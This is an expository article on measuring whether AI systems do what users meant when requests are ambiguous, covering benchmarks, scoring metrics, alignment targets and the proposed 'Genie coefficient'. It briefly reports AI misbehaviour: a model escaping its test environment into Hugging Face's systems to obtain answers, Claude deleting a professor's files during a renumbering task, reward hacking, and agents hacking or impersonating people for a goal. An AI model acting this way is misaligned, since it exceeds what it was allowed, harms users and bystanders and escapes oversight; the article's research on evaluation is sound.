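# Measuring whether an AI did what the user meant when the user's intent is ambiguous

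## Requests that leave open what the user wants

Intent fidelity is the degree to which an AI system's output or actions match what the user wanted from a request. It differs from skill at a fully described task, since an assistant can do excellent work that the user didn't want. Measuring it requires a record of what the user wanted, and the wording of a request often provides only part of that record.

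Suppose, for illustration, that 100 users each upload a workbook to an AI assistant and type "clean up this spreadsheet". Sixty want only the formatting tidied, and the other 40 also want duplicate rows deleted. An assistant that always tidies only the formatting satisfies 60 users. One that always deletes duplicates as well satisfies 40 and removes data that the other 60 wanted to keep, which is usually a worse mistake than leaving rows that a second request could remove. No fixed response satisfies more than 60 of the 100, however good the assistant is with spreadsheets. An assistant that first asks about duplicates could satisfy everyone, though some users will find the question tiresome.

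The scores an evaluator gives these assistants depend on the ground truth, meaning whatever the evaluation treats as the correct answer. If the answer key is a workbook that someone prepared under reading A, the assistant that only reformats scores 100% and the one that deletes duplicates scores zero. If someone prepared the key under reading B, the scores swap, even though the assistants behave the same way. The assistant that asks a question may get no score at all, because many tests have nobody to answer it.

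### Kinds of underspecification

An underspecified request omits information needed to tell a good response from a bad one. "Clean up this spreadsheet" is also ambiguous, because it has two distinct readings and each describes a complete job. But if the workbook has eleven sheets and the user wants only one of them cleaned, thinking about the meaning of "clean up" won't reveal which. *LHAW* (2026), a benchmark of long tasks, distinguishes ambiguous requests, which lead to several different but complete answers, from requests that lack critical information, which have no solution until someone supplies it. *Do LLMs Know What to Ask and When?* (Huang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) studies only missing information and measures it by the smallest number of unknown facts that would together settle the answer.

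Researchers use "underspecified" and "ambiguous" differently. Both of those papers distinguish the two, but Huang, Barlacchi and Pezzelle (2026), in *Who is the richest club in the championship?*, use "underspecified" to cover both. Their usage includes questions with a missing piece ("what's the capital?"), an unclear reference ("the Giants", which could mean the football or the baseball team) or an unstated standard ("the best smartwatches").

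An unstated standard is often a matter of taste, such as a preference about fonts or header colours. Unstated taste is easy to confuse with indifference. In *How Systems Treat Intent*, Ram, Kumaran and colleagues (2026) reviewed 198 papers on interactive AI systems and classified what each design presupposes about the details a user leaves out. The user may be happy with any reasonable choice, may have a specific answer in mind but not have conveyed it, or may care about the detail but not yet have formed a preference. A grey header is therefore a mistake if the user hates grey, but not if they don't care about the colour.

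A request can also be clear and still have many good answers. *On Epistemic Diversity in Large Language Models* (Kirsten, Krämer and Zafar, 2026) gives the example of the theorem that there are infinitely many primes, which has at least 200 known proofs. If a user asks for a proof of this theorem, a scorer who accepts only Euclid's has misunderstood the request.

It is harder to evaluate an AI's response to undecided users, because they don't yet have a finished preference to record when they make the request. *DiscoverLLM* (2026) gives the example of someone who asks for a poem with an animal in it, receives one about a dog, and only then realises that they want the animal to be a pet. *Beyond expert users* (2026) criticises earlier work for modelling users as experts who can answer any question about their own preferences. Under that assumption, an agent does best by asking a large number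 of questions at the start, which would not help a user who has never thought about duplicate rows in their data.

The 60–40 split in the example comes from users who each know which reading they want. A hundred undecided users who pick reading A six times in ten when pressed would produce about the same tally, and an evaluator who has only the tally cannot tell which group produced it. A clarifying question would reveal the preferences decided users already have, but it would help undecided users form theirs.

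Contested intent arises when people who can each claim to say what was meant disagree, or when one user's own wishes conflict. For example, an accountant and an auditor may share the workbook, and the auditor may want to keep the duplicates as evidence of double billing. *Multi-User Large Language Model Agents* (2026) includes 1,298 scenarios in which two to ten users give instructions. Its prompt includes a rule to follow the user with higher authority when instructions conflict. This rule makes scoring possible, but a good score then shows that the model respects a ranking it was given, and many shared spreadsheets have no such ranking.

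### Misreading a task and failing to carry it out

A bad result can come from doing the wrong task or from doing the right task badly. Yang, Deen and colleagues (2026), in *Prospective Interpretation Risk*, separate the two formally. Their subject is messages between language models, but the scheme fits a person's request equally well. A sender with an intended task z* writes a message m; the receiver reconstructs a task Z from it and then takes an action A:

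z* → m → Z → A

Interpretation fails when Z is not equivalent to z*. Execution fails when the score of A falls below a set threshold. Their example is the question "Who designed this building?", which asks for a person's name. A receiver that replies "an architect" has misinterpreted the question, while one that names the wrong architect has understood it but failed in execution.

The two failures can occur in any combination, and an ordinary answer check misses one of these combinations. Suppose a user wants reading A, the assistant takes the request as reading B, and the workbook happens to contain no duplicates. The assistant finds no rows to delete and returns the correct file. The file passes the check, but the same assistant will delete rows from the next workbook that has duplicates. To catch such cases, Yang and colleagues ask the receiver, in a separate call, to pick the description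 that best matches the request: the intended task, a nearby alternative, or "none of these/unclear". They acknowledge that showing the options may change how the receiver reads the message, so its choice may not match the reading it acts on when it does the work.

A model can be good at a task but bad at finding out which task the user wants. *Interactive Task Alignment as a POMDP* (Dai, He and colleagues, 2026) tested 14 models, including GPT-5.4 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, on shopping, coding and professional work. On the original shopping tasks, which specified everything, the models scored between 81% and 88%. Then a language model played the user, opening with a vague request such as "I need something to keep him busy" and answering the tested model's questions. When the models committed to a purchase, they ranked the intended product first among 15 candidates in only 22% of conversations on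 average. The figures for professional work and coding were 28% and 32%, and human participants in the same setting reached 48%. Dai and colleagues ran the models with reasoning off or at its lowest setting, so these results may understate the models' abilities.

An AI can also act against the user's intent when the request is unambiguous. In November 2026, Tom's Hardware reported in *Rogue AI tasked with renumbering pages accidentally deletes law professor's entire syllabus* that Anthropic's Claude had deleted a syllabus and a year of William Baude's lecture notes. No reasonable reading of a request to renumber pages includes deleting them. Baude later recovered the files through Dropbox.

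### The usual ways to score an AI

A benchmark is a fixed set of tasks with a rule for scoring the results. The oldest kind of rule compares the output with a reference answer. *BERT-as-a-Judge* (2026) describes the backbone of language-model evaluation as tasks whose outputs "can be unambiguously judged as correct or incorrect". This requires each question to have one intended answer and the answer key to contain it, which is often not the case. Huang, Barlacchi and Pezzelle ran a classifier over four question-answering benchmarks, and it marked between 15.9% (TriviaQA) and 53.4% (FRAMES) of the questions as underspecified. The classifier agreed with existing labels only 71% to 77% of the time. That error is large relative to 15.9%, so the exact percentages deserve little weight. One benchmark question, which the paper uses in its title, asks for the richest club in the championship without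 specifying which championship or what counts as rich. The answer key says Manchester City, while GPT-4o answered Leicester City.

Some benchmark builders remove ambiguity from their tasks. *SpreadsheetBench 2* (2026) compares an agent's workbook with one that financial experts prepared, and counts a task as solved only if every cell matches. Every task must have a unique, deterministic solution, and two experts who had no part in writing the task must be able to reach that solution from the instruction and the input file alone. Instructions average 429 words. "Clean up this spreadsheet" would not qualify, because one reviewer might delete the duplicates and another might leave them. The builders would rewrite the instruction until the two agreed. Charts can be right in many ways, so the benchmark grades them against a list of expert criteria instead.

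In pairwise preference evaluation, a rater sees two outputs and picks the better one without an answer key. In the related method of direct rating, the rater scores a single output on a scale. Both methods rest on the unstated assumption that the rater knows what the user wanted. Malaviya, Chang and colleagues (2024), in *Contextualized Evaluations*, call this kind of evaluation ill-posed for underspecified queries. A cheerful answer to "Is coffee good for you?" may suit most people but be unacceptable to someone with high blood pressure, and a rater who does not know who asked has to guess. When Malaviya and colleagues supplied this kind of background, the winner changed in some comparisons between models.

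Rubrics break the judgement into separate yes-or-no criteria. HealthBench, a test of medical chat assistants, has 48,562 of them for 5,000 conversations, and some subtract points when the output meets them. Criteria make a score easier to inspect, but whoever writes them must first interpret the request. The experts who wrote the criteria for *RubricBench* (2026) saw only the instruction, not any responses. This keeps the responses from influencing the criteria, but it also makes the writer's interpretation the standard. For the spreadsheet, one expert might write "no rows removed" and another "no duplicate rows remain", and no output could meet both if the workbook had duplicates.

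Programming benchmarks commonly use executable tests. SWE-bench, the best-known family of these benchmarks, takes issues (bug reports or feature requests) from the code-sharing site GitHub and pairs each with tests that run against the agent's code. This assumes that the tests capture what the person who filed the issue wanted, and that the description gives an agent a fair chance of working that out. Real requests contain much less detail than those in the benchmark. Kim, Gwon and colleagues (2026), in *RealSWE*, used GPT-5.4 to classify the contents of 718 opening requests from developers to coding agents. In 88% of them, the developer stated the problem and added at most limited context, such as a link or a date, compared with only 7% of benchmark tasks. Cutting 381 benchmark tasks down to realistic requests lowered the success rate of seven models by an average of 6.4 percentage points.

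Kim and colleagues also measured which details helped the models. For bug fixes, a statement of the desired behaviour raised success by 8 points, while steps for reproducing the bug and facts about the software environment did not measurably help. This suggests that short requests lower success mainly because they leave out what the developer wanted. If the main problem were that they make bugs harder to find, the reproduction steps should have helped.

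An automated judge is a language model that rates outputs in place of a person. It can compare pairs, give marks or apply a rubric. It keeps the method's existing assumption about intent, but the model's guess about the user replaces the rater's. It also adds its own errors. Pombal, Rei and Martins (2026), in *Self-Preference Bias in Rubric-Based Evaluation of Large Language Models*, turned programming tests into criteria with a checkable right verdict and looked for failures that judges wrongly passed. Even with these clear criteria, GPT-5 wrongly passed its own failed outputs about 20 times as often as those of unrelated models, although it was the most accurate of the twelve judges on that benchmark, with 97% of its verdicts correct.

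### How common underspecified requests are

Malaviya and colleagues drew 3,580 queries from five datasets that researchers use to compare language models. Of these, 2,500 came from Chatbot Arena, where visitors vote between two models' answers. GPT-4o then labelled each query and could give it more than one label.

| Label | Example | Share of queries |
|---|---|---|
| Open-ended | "Can you summarize recent work on mRNAs?" | 76.17% |
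| Closed-ended | "What is the capital of France?" | 27.46% |
| Subjective | "Who is the greatest philosopher from the 20th century?" | 18.69% |
| Incomplete | "What is the best team in the league?" | 18.27% |
| Ambiguous | "What is a transformer?" | 1.87% |

The shares add up to 142% because the labels overlap. At least 3.6% of the queries are labelled both "open-ended" and "closed-ended", which look like opposites, because those two shares alone sum to more than 100%. Both labels may be correct for a message that contains two questions, or the language model may have applied them loosely.

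The 76% overstates how many users were unclear if it is read that way. Someone who asks for a summary of mRNA research has left length and level open, but several different summaries might please them. The 1.87%, about 67 queries, would understate the share of requests that different users mean differently, because it covers only a narrow sort of ambiguity, such as a word with two senses. "Clean up this spreadsheet" could easily have been labelled "open-ended" or "incomplete" instead. Malaviya and colleagues also came closer to the practical question by having GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Gemini 1.5 Pro classify whether each query needed further context for a response. All three classified 1,881 of the 3,580 queries, or 53%, as needing it.

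Kirsten and colleagues had GPT-4o label 500 questions from WildChat, a collection of a million real conversations with ChatGPT. It labelled more than 75% of them underspecified, a much higher figure than the 18% for incomplete queries. The sample included only questions of 15 to 100 characters, which favours terse ones, and the label applied to any query without enough detail for a concrete answer. GPT-4o assigned the labels in both studies, so the gap comes more from the choice of queries and the wording of the categories than from the labeller.

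## What counts as what the user meant

Anyone who writes an answer key for "clean up this spreadsheet" has to decide whether it should record the words the user typed, the thought behind them, or the request the user would have made with better information. Gabriel (2020), in *Artificial Intelligence, Values, and Alignment*, lists six candidates for the goal designers should give an AI system: instructions, expressed intentions, revealed preferences, informed preferences, interests and values. An evaluator who scores a system against a person's wishes faces the same choice.

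Suppose a bookkeeper types the request and wants the duplicate rows deleted because she thinks they are typing errors. The rows are actually accurate. Her firm paid a supplier twice, and she approved both payments. The table shows what an assistant should do with the rows under each of five targets. The answer sometimes depends on what she would do if she knew the truth, and on whether anyone would find out.

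| If she knew the rows were real, she would | Instruction | Intention | Informed choice | Interests | Shared norms |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| keep them, to claim the money back | Either | Delete | Keep | Keep | Keep |
| delete them to hide her mistake, and someone would find out | Either | Delete | Delete | Keep | Keep |
| delete them to hide her mistake, and nobody would find out | Either | Delete | Delete | Delete | Keep |

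### The candidate targets

The literal instruction is on record, so a scorer can check an output against it without guessing at anyone's thoughts. This works well for a request such as "put every date in day-month-year order". But instructions rarely state everything the user wants. Gabriel recalls King Midas, who asked that everything he touched turn to gold and got it. In the computer game CoastRunners, an AI agent trained to maximise its score went round in circles and never finished the race. The bookkeeper's instruction, taken literally, rules out almost nothing. Both workbooks count as clean, and an empty one would too if the instruction were read literally enough.

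The intention behind the words is closer to what people usually mean by "what I wanted". The user is the authority on it, and an evaluator can record it by asking her before the assistant starts work. Gabriel thinks researchers are right to try to close the gap between instruction and intention, but points out that intentions can be misinformed, irrational or harmful. An assistant that deletes the bookkeeper's rows gets full marks for intention in every case in the table, including the one where she would be horrified to learn what it had removed.

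An evaluator could also watch what people choose. *The Ethics of Advanced AI Assistants* (2024) describes existing alignment work as relying heavily on preferences of this kind, such as those that clicks suggest. Working back from choices to wishes requires a model of how people choose. The most common one in AI, according to Zhi-Xuan, Carroll and colleagues (2024), in *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment*, is Boltzmann rationality. It makes the probability of a choice c depend on the utility U that the person expects from it:

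P(c) ∝ exp(β E[U(c)])

The parameter β measures how reliably the person chooses the better option. At zero they choose at random, and as β grows they come closer to always picking the best option. Suppose a user compares the two finished workbooks many times. Workbook A has only had its formatting tidied, while workbook B has also had its duplicates deleted. If the user picks A in 60% of trials, the odds of picking A are 1.5 to 1, so β(U_A − U_B) = ln 1.5, or about 0.41.

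The choices determine only the product of how strongly a person prefers an option and how carefully they choose. A strong preference with careless choosing fits the choices as well as a faint preference with careful choosing. If both factors change sign, the product stays the same, so the choices also fit someone who prefers deletion but tends to pick what they like less. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues cite a 2018 result by Armstrong and Mindermann that even favouring simpler explanations does not rule out such absurd ones. An evaluator can therefore infer little about people's wishes from a tally of votes without assuming that people mostly choose what they want.

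Under informed choice, the target is what the user would want if she were rational and knew the relevant facts, so in the table's first case the assistant should keep the rows. An evaluator can approximate this by telling the bookkeeper about the double payment and asking her again. But someone has to decide which facts to tell her, and Gabriel notes that this correction takes the method beyond observation. Information also doesn't improve a person's aims. In the table's other two cases, knowing the truth gives the bookkeeper a stronger reason to destroy the evidence.

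If the target is the user's interests, the assistant should do what is objectively best for her. Gabriel supports this target by arguing that people disagree less about the core of well-being, such as health and security, than about what it is rational to want. A system with this target would not help users harm themselves. But an act can be in a person's interest without being permissible, as in Gabriel's example of theft. If nobody would ever discover the deletion, the bookkeeper's narrow interest may favour it. The target also gives little guidance for most office work, since her well-being hardly depends on the colour of a header.

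Gabriel favours principles that people with different moral beliefs could each accept. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues also move away from preferences, to the standards of a social role. They would hold a general-purpose assistant to the ideal of a good assistant and a narrower system to criteria for its task. Everyone with a stake would negotiate these standards. On most accounts of its role, a bookkeeping assistant would not silently destroy payment records, even if the bookkeeper wanted it to. This approach gives the auditor a say in the standards, which don't change with the user's mood.

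But few such negotiations have taken place, so in practice the people who build a benchmark write the norms. People can also agree on a norm's wording but disagree about what it means. Gabriel discusses a survey of 84 AI ethics documents that found convergence on five principles, including fairness, but substantial differences in how the documents interpreted them. A bookkeeper and an auditor could both endorse "keep accurate records" and still score the same workbook differently. An assistant can even satisfy a norm by ignoring the user. If accepted practice is to keep every row, an assistant follows the norm when it refuses a user's request to delete real typing errors.

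*What are human values, and how do we align AI to them?* (2024) criticises Gabriel's definition of values as too vague to use in practice. It proposes defining values as the criteria people use to make choices, excluding those that only serve another goal. An evaluator could ask the bookkeeper about rows she has deleted before and what she checked before deleting them. If she checked whether anyone would need to trace the payment, that criterion would also apply to cases she has never mentioned, such as this one.

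### What developers ask of their models

OpenAI's Model Spec describes how the company wants its models to behave, and was revised on 29 October 2026. OpenAI writes in *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI* that it wants models to understand intentions and values well enough to use judgement where their instructions don't cover a situation. Newsroom America's *OpenAI Updates Model Spec Around Five Core Values* (2026) lists faithfulness to human intent as the first of the five values. It also describes a new subsection on how earlier conversations, memories and other context should shape a model's view of what people want.

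*OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes a passage in which OpenAI rejects both a model that follows instructions only literally and one that "privately decides what someone 'really' wants". The model should consider how the user might react to relevant information or overlooked consequences, and mention them when appropriate. For example, a user might later regret sending an angry email. But the model must not treat its prediction of what the user will eventually decide as a decision the user has already made.

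In Gabriel's terms, OpenAI makes intention the target and uses informed choice as a reason to speak up. The assistant should tell the bookkeeper that the rows look like real payments and then leave the decision to her, unless a rule against harm applies. Scoring this requires checking whether the assistant told her and whether it then did what she decided. A test that ends after the assistant's first reply can check only whether it told her.

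Mowshowitz's main criticism is that many of the new examples in the Spec have overdetermined answers, meaning that several considerations all support the same answer, so the examples give little help with difficult cases. If evaluators built test items from such examples, a model could pass them all without showing which target it follows when the targets conflict.

Anthropic's counterpart is *Claude's Constitution* (2026), which the company calls the final authority on its vision for Claude, while conceding that Claude's behaviour may not always reflect it. Mowshowitz contrasts its emphasis on character and virtue with the rules of action in OpenAI's Spec. A rater can check a deleted row against a rule about deletions fairly mechanically, but needs more judgement to check it against an account of good character.

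OpenAI also scores its models against the Spec, and found overall compliance of 72% for GPT-4o, 80% for o3, 89% for GPT-5 Thinking and 87% for GPT-5.4 Thinking, all of which predate the October 2026 revision. The ground truth in these tests is OpenAI's own account of ideal behaviour, which includes personality and tone. Some or all of the 17-point rise from GPT-4o to GPT-5 Thinking could therefore come from something other than a better grasp of what users mean.

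### When there is no single, settled intent

An undecided user may still have settled part of what they want. Gabriel cites the philosopher Michael Bratman, who holds that intentions are typically partial and that people fill in the details later as they need them. A user may have decided that the workbook must be presentable by Friday and that the totals must stay correct, without having thought about duplicates. A scorer can check the totals against what the user wants, but the user has not yet formed an intention about the duplicates when making the request. Anyone who writes an answer key that requires a particular treatment of them is therefore inventing that intention.

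The Boltzmann model has the same flaw in mathematical form. It represents an undecided user who picks reading A six times in ten as someone with a mild, fixed preference for A and some noise. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues object that utility functions assume complete preferences, whereas people construct their preferences from reasons and values. The alternatives they list include partial orders, in which neither of two options has to rank above the other. A scorer using a partial order could accept both workbooks.

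The scorer could still check whether the assistant left the choice open, for example by moving duplicates to a second sheet instead of deleting them without a backup. The scorer could also ask the user at the end which outcome they prefer and score against that, but the assistant's questions and drafts may have helped create the preference.

A user who changes their mind has an intent at each moment, so the score depends on which moment the evaluator picks. Suppose the bookkeeper asks the assistant on Monday to delete the duplicates, then wants them back on Thursday. The assistant did what she wanted on Monday, but a rater who asks her on Thursday will record a failure. Her reason for changing her mind also matters. If she has learned that the payments were real, the deletion was not what she would have chosen had she known. If she changed her mind only because a new manager likes long records,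 the deletion matched both what she wanted on Monday and what she would have chosen with full information.

Under the October 2025 version of the Model Spec (OpenAI, 2025), a later message overrides an earlier one from the same source. When it is hard to tell whether the user has changed the subject, the model should lean towards treating the earlier context as still relevant. These rules cover which instruction the model should follow next, but not how to grade work it did before the instructions changed. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues think it is unclear what it means to align with a person whose preferences change or conflict across contexts, which is part of their case for role-based standards.

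A different problem arises when the operator (the company that builds a product on a model) and the product's user disagree. OpenAI, which calls operators "developers", gives their instructions more authority than the user's, and Mowshowitz finds this chain of command fundamentally unchanged in the 2026 revision. Suppose an accounting app's operator forbids the assistant to delete rows, and the bookkeeper asks it to delete some. Both intents are clear. Under the chain of command, the assistant should obey the operator, but if it refuses, it still hasn't done what the bookkeeper meant. OpenAI acknowledges that users may not know the operator's messages exist, so the bookkeeper could give the assistant a low satisfaction rating for following an instruction she never saw.

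Colleagues of equal standing have no chain of command. Suppose three of them can keep the duplicates in place, move them to a second sheet, or delete them:

- The auditor ranks keeping first, then moving, then deleting.
- The accountant wants a clean main sheet and ranks moving first, then deleting, then keeping.
- The office manager uses software that rejects extra sheets, and ranks deleting first, then keeping, then moving.

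The team votes two to one for keeping over moving, for moving over deleting, and for deleting over keeping. Each option loses to another, so majority voting cannot produce an answer key. Gabriel traces such results from Condorcet to Kenneth Arrow, whose successors have shown that any rule for consistently combining individual rankings violates at least one very mild condition of reasonableness.

An evaluator can still record what each colleague wanted and report three scores, or score the assistant against a procedure that all three would accept. Gabriel borrows the philosopher John Rawls's test of fairness, in which people choose principles without knowing which position they will occupy. People who didn't know whether they would be the auditor or the office manager would plausibly want the assistant to ask before deleting anything. An assistant that asks would score well, but the score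 would measure whether it followed a fair procedure, since the team has no joint intent for the assistant to match.

### The Genie coefficient

In July 2026 the security technologist Bruce Schneier and his co-author Barath Raghavan proposed the "Genie coefficient", a measure of how far AI agents stray from what people mean. *Measuring the Tendency of AI Agents to Go Rogue* begins with an unreleased OpenAI model that was taking a test of its hacking ability. To get the answers, the model broke out of its test environment and into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Schneier and Raghavan compare this to a genie that grants a wish in a way the wisher never wanted. The name is also a pun on the Gini coefficient, which economists use to measure inequality.

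Schneier on Security's *Why AI Needs a "Genie Coefficient"* distinguishes two kinds of genie. A "Dionysus" genie, named after the god who granted Midas's wish, takes a request literally and produces something the user never intended, such as a coffee plantation for someone who asked for coffee. A "golem" genie does the right task but causes harm along the way, for example by hacking an airline to book a flight. Neither kind includes plain errors, such as supplying second-quarter figures instead of third-quarter ones, or cases in which an outsider has tricked the agent.

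Neither essay gives a formula, and they define the gap differently. The July essay defines it as the difference between the words people use and what they mean by them. That difference exists before any AI has acted, so it can't be used to rank two agents given the same request. The longer essay defines the gap as the difference between what the user asked for and what the AI did. Taken literally, this definition would give Dionysus a perfect score, because Midas got exactly what he asked for. To fit the examples, a measure has to compare what the user meant with what the AI did.

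The longer essay's actual test is whether the system did what a reasonable person would have taken the request to mean. This shared norm is practical because evaluators can write test cases without knowing what a particular user was thinking, and courts already apply a similar standard to people. But the reasonable reading can differ from what the user meant. Suppose a reasonable person would accept "clean up this spreadsheet" as meaning either tidying only the formatting or deleting duplicates as well. An assistant that always does the first is not a genie, and neither is one that always does the second. Yet in the example of 100 users, the first disappoints 40 people and the second 60. The coefficient would detect an agent that returned an empty workbook, but not one that made the more ordinary mistake of choosing the wrong sensible reading.

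Golem behaviour can please the user while harming other people. In one of the essay's examples, an agent poses as millions of buyers to get its user a concert ticket. The user may be delighted, since only the others in the queue are harmed. An evaluator needs a norm that protects bystanders to count this as a failure. A combined coefficient would therefore mix failures to understand the user with harm to other people, and the essay sensibly recommends measuring the two kinds of genie separately as well as together.

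Schneier and Raghavan go too far when they also claim that nothing yet scores whether a system does what its user meant. Dai and colleagues' shopping test, for example, scores whether a model can work out which product a vague request refers to. The longer essay is more convincing when it describes existing work on reward hacking (gaming an objective) and on customer-support agents as scattered, unconnected research.

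Its benchmark design is more concrete than its definition. Each task would include a tempting option that fits the literal request but that a reasonable person would reject, or the same request would appear in several contexts that call for different actions. Testers would run each model in several harnesses, the software that controls its tools and freedom to act, to learn which limits keep it to what the user meant. They would also measure whether the agent finishes the task, because an agent that stalls or keeps asking questions could otherwise earn a perfect score.

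The essay also recommends weighting each failure by the harm it causes. Suppose the evaluators score the two spreadsheet assistants against each user's own wish, and count wrongly deleted rows as five times as bad as leftover duplicates. The totals change from 40 and 60 failures to 40 and 300 points of harm. The factor of five comes from a judgement about the users' interests, so two teams could agree on every verdict and still publish different coefficients.

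## Benchmarks that list the possible readings

In these benchmarks, annotators list every acceptable reading of a request, with an answer for each, and a model is scored on how much of the list its response covers. If "clean up this spreadsheet" has two reasonable readings, for example, the answer key can include a finished workbook for each. This way, nobody has to guess which reading a particular user had in mind, but a response can cover half the list without giving that user what they wanted.

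### AmbigQA

*AmbigQA* (Min, Michael and colleagues, 2020) is one of the first large benchmarks of this kind. It contains 14,042 questions that people had typed into Google and that earlier work had treated as having one answer each. Paid annotators searched Wikipedia for every plausible answer, then rewrote the question to fit each one. Someone who asks when the first Harry Potter film came out, for example, might mean the London premiere on 4 November 2001 or the release in cinemas on 16 November. More than half of the questions in the development and test sets had several answers.

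The model has to produce the answers without knowing how many there are. It also has to rewrite the question for each answer, because a reader given only two dates can't tell which is the premiere.

### Precision, recall and F1 over readings

Suppose the key lists n readings and the model gives m answers, of which c match different readings on the list. Precision is the share of the model's answers that are correct, and recall is the share of the listed readings that it covers. F1 combines the two:

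precision = c/m, recall = c/n

F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall) = 2c/(m + n)

When a request has two valid readings, a model that gives a single correct answer has a precision of 1 and a recall of 0.5, so its F1 is 0.67. A model that gives four answers, including both correct ones, has a precision of 0.5 and a recall of 1, so its F1 is also 0.67. The table applies these measures to the 100 users from the earlier spreadsheet example, except that the assistant may now return several files.

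| Files returned | Precision | Recall | F1 | Users who receive the file they want |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Formatting tidied | 1 | 0.5 | 0.67 | 60 |
| Duplicates also deleted | 1 | 0.5 | 0.67 | 40 |
| Both of these | 1 | 1 | 1 | 100 |
| Both of these and two wrong files | 0.5 | 1 | 0.67 | 100, if they can tell which it is |

Three of these responses have the same F1, but users would experience them very differently. Someone who receives one file gets no hint that the request had another reading, and may not notice that rows are missing. Someone who receives four files has the right one, but must find it among the four, two of which nobody wanted. This is easy when the answers are labelled film dates, but hard when they are workbooks of several thousand rows.

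The first two rows of the table tie because F1 gives every listed reading equal weight. Min and colleagues define the listed answers as equally plausible, but they found exceptions when they examined 50 of their best system's outputs. In 15 outputs the model gave only one of several listed answers, and in four of those it had arguably chosen the most likely one, such as a song's famous performer rather than its little-known writer. The answer key can also include readings that few people would hold. For "When does the new family guy season come out?" it lists the dates of three seasons, though the person asking presumably wanted the newest. An evaluator could weight readings by how many people hold them, but a list from two or three annotators doesn't contain that information.

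F1 also rewards hedging. Suppose the key lists two readings and the model answers only one, correctly. It scores 0.67. Adding a second answer raises the score to 1 if that answer is right and lowers it to 0.5 if it is wrong, so the model gains on average whenever the second answer has more than a one-in-three chance of being right, even if it is probably wrong. If the key lists only one reading, the same extra answer lowers the score from 1 to 0.67. If a model can't tell the two kinds of question apart, its best policy depends on what share of the questions are ambiguous.

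The systems of 2020, by contrast, gave too few answers. The best system reached 49.6% precision and 25.3% recall on questions with several listed answers.

### AMBROSIA and CLAMBER

AmbigQA's annotators had the whole of Wikipedia to search, so they could easily overlook a reading. Saparina and Lapata (2024), in *AMBROSIA*, avoided much of this problem by generating 846 small databases around ambiguities they had planned in advance. A model has to translate each question into SQL, the standard language for querying databases. The benchmark has 1,277 ambiguous questions of three types:

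- **Scope:** "What activities does each gym offer?" may ask for a separate list for each gym, or for the activities that all the gyms share.
- **Attachment:** in a request for "screenwriters and editors on a work-for-hire" contract, the contract may apply to both groups or only to the editors.
- **Vagueness:** "Who issued CD Special?" may ask for the bank, the branch or both.

Saparina and Lapata ran the query for each reading to check that it returned a different, non-empty result. A scorer can then run the model's queries and compare results, without judging the wording.

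The models were told that questions might be ambiguous and were asked for one query per reading. Llama 3 70B, an open model from Meta, did best, but it covered only 30.7% of the listed readings and found every reading for 1.9% of ambiguous questions. GPT-4o covered 27.1% and found every reading for 0.4%.

Some of these failures could come from poor SQL, since Llama covered only 64.5% of readings even when the question stated them clearly. The scope questions help separate this cause from a failure to find the readings. Each has two readings, and Llama answered 90.4% of the clear versions correctly. Even if it never missed both versions of the same question, it could write both queries for at least 81% of the scope questions. When it had to find the readings itself, it gave both for 2.9%, and 83.5% of its correct answers used the gym-by-gym kind of reading. The evidence is much weaker for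 the attachment questions, because Llama answered only 24% of the clear versions correctly.

*CLAMBER* (2024) tests an earlier step, whether a model can identify an ambiguous query and clarify it. It has roughly 12,000 items and concludes that the models of the time had difficulty with both tasks. The benchmark sorts ambiguity into eight categories. In *Diversity is Not Ambiguity*, Lee, Park and colleagues (2026) criticise these categories for overlapping. "How should I organize my desk?" fits two of them, "what" and "whom". Lee and colleagues don't consider the question ambiguous, since it has one reading and many compatible answers.

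### Who decides that the list is complete

When two AmbigQA annotators worked separately on the same questions, their lists agreed at only 60.8 F1. Min and colleagues therefore had a third person check and merge the lists for the development and test sets. On a sample of 50 merged lists, the researchers' own judgements agreed with the workers' at 89.0 F1. Each training question had only one annotator and no check. In the training set, 47% of questions have several answers, compared with 51% in the development set, probably in part because the single annotator missed some readings.

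Annotators need a rule for what counts as a separate reading. Lee and colleagues rechecked 1,679 AmbigQA questions under a stricter definition, in which a question is ambiguous only if its valid answers cannot all be true under a single reading. They changed 206 questions from ambiguous to unambiguous, about a third of the questions previously labelled ambiguous. One was about where the oldest bristlecone pine is. AmbigQA's answer key lists the peak, the state and the country as different answers, but all three describe the same place. Lee and colleagues also added missing answers to 56 questions. They found that only 15 questions labelled unambiguous had a competing reading the annotators had overlooked, so most of the relabelling came from the new definition rather than from gaps in the annotators' searches.

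The stricter definition can also remove distinctions that matter to a user. When a question asks who sings a song, Lee and colleagues merge the band and the vocalist because one reply can truthfully name both. AmbigQA lists the group and the lead singer of "What a Beautiful Name" as answers to two different questions. A user compiling a list of vocalists has no use for the group's name alone. A model that gives only the group's name has covered half of AmbigQA's list, but under the merging rule the question is unambiguous and the model has answered it.

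These benchmarks exclude some kinds of unclear requests. Lee and colleagues left out questions whose answers change over time or depend on the user, such as "What's my IP address?". AMBROSIA's definition of ambiguity doesn't cover uncertainty about the output's format, such as whether a user who asks for films wants extra columns. These exclusions keep the answer keys stable, but many everyday requests are unclear in these ways.

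### Training a model to list readings

Saparina and Lapata (2025), in *Reasoning about Intent for Ambiguous Requests*, trained Qwen3 4B, a small open model with four billion parameters, to write out up to five readings, each with its own answer. They used reinforcement learning, which makes a model more likely to repeat outputs that earn a high reward. The model wrote 16 responses to each training question. A program matched the answers in each response one-to-one with those in the answer key, so a repeated answer could not earn credit twice.

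For ambiguous questions, the reward was recall, so extra answers did not lower it, up to the limit of five. For questions with one listed answer, it was precision, which falls with every unnecessary addition. The training data needed only the list of correct answers, not written readings or clarifying questions. Saparina and Lapata also repeated ambiguous examples until they outnumbered clear ones three to one.

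They then compared the trained model with larger ones on AMBROSIA. All figures are percentages.

| Model | Recall, ambiguous | Precision, ambiguous | All readings found | Recall, clear | Precision, clear |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3 4B after training | 82.4 | 77.5 | 74.1 | 88.7 | 74.7 |
| GPT-5.4, high reasoning effort | 50.3 | 45.7 | 16.0 | 82.2 | 53.8 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 49.5 | 51.8 | 14.5 | 75.1 | 51.8 |
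| Qwen3 4B before training | 22.5 | 30.8 | 3.8 | 22.0 | 18.8 |

GPT-5.4 improved only a little with more reasoning, finding all the readings for 8.4% of ambiguous questions at low effort and 16.0% at high effort. Saparina and Lapata conclude that handling ambiguity depends more on targeted training than on a larger model or more computation.

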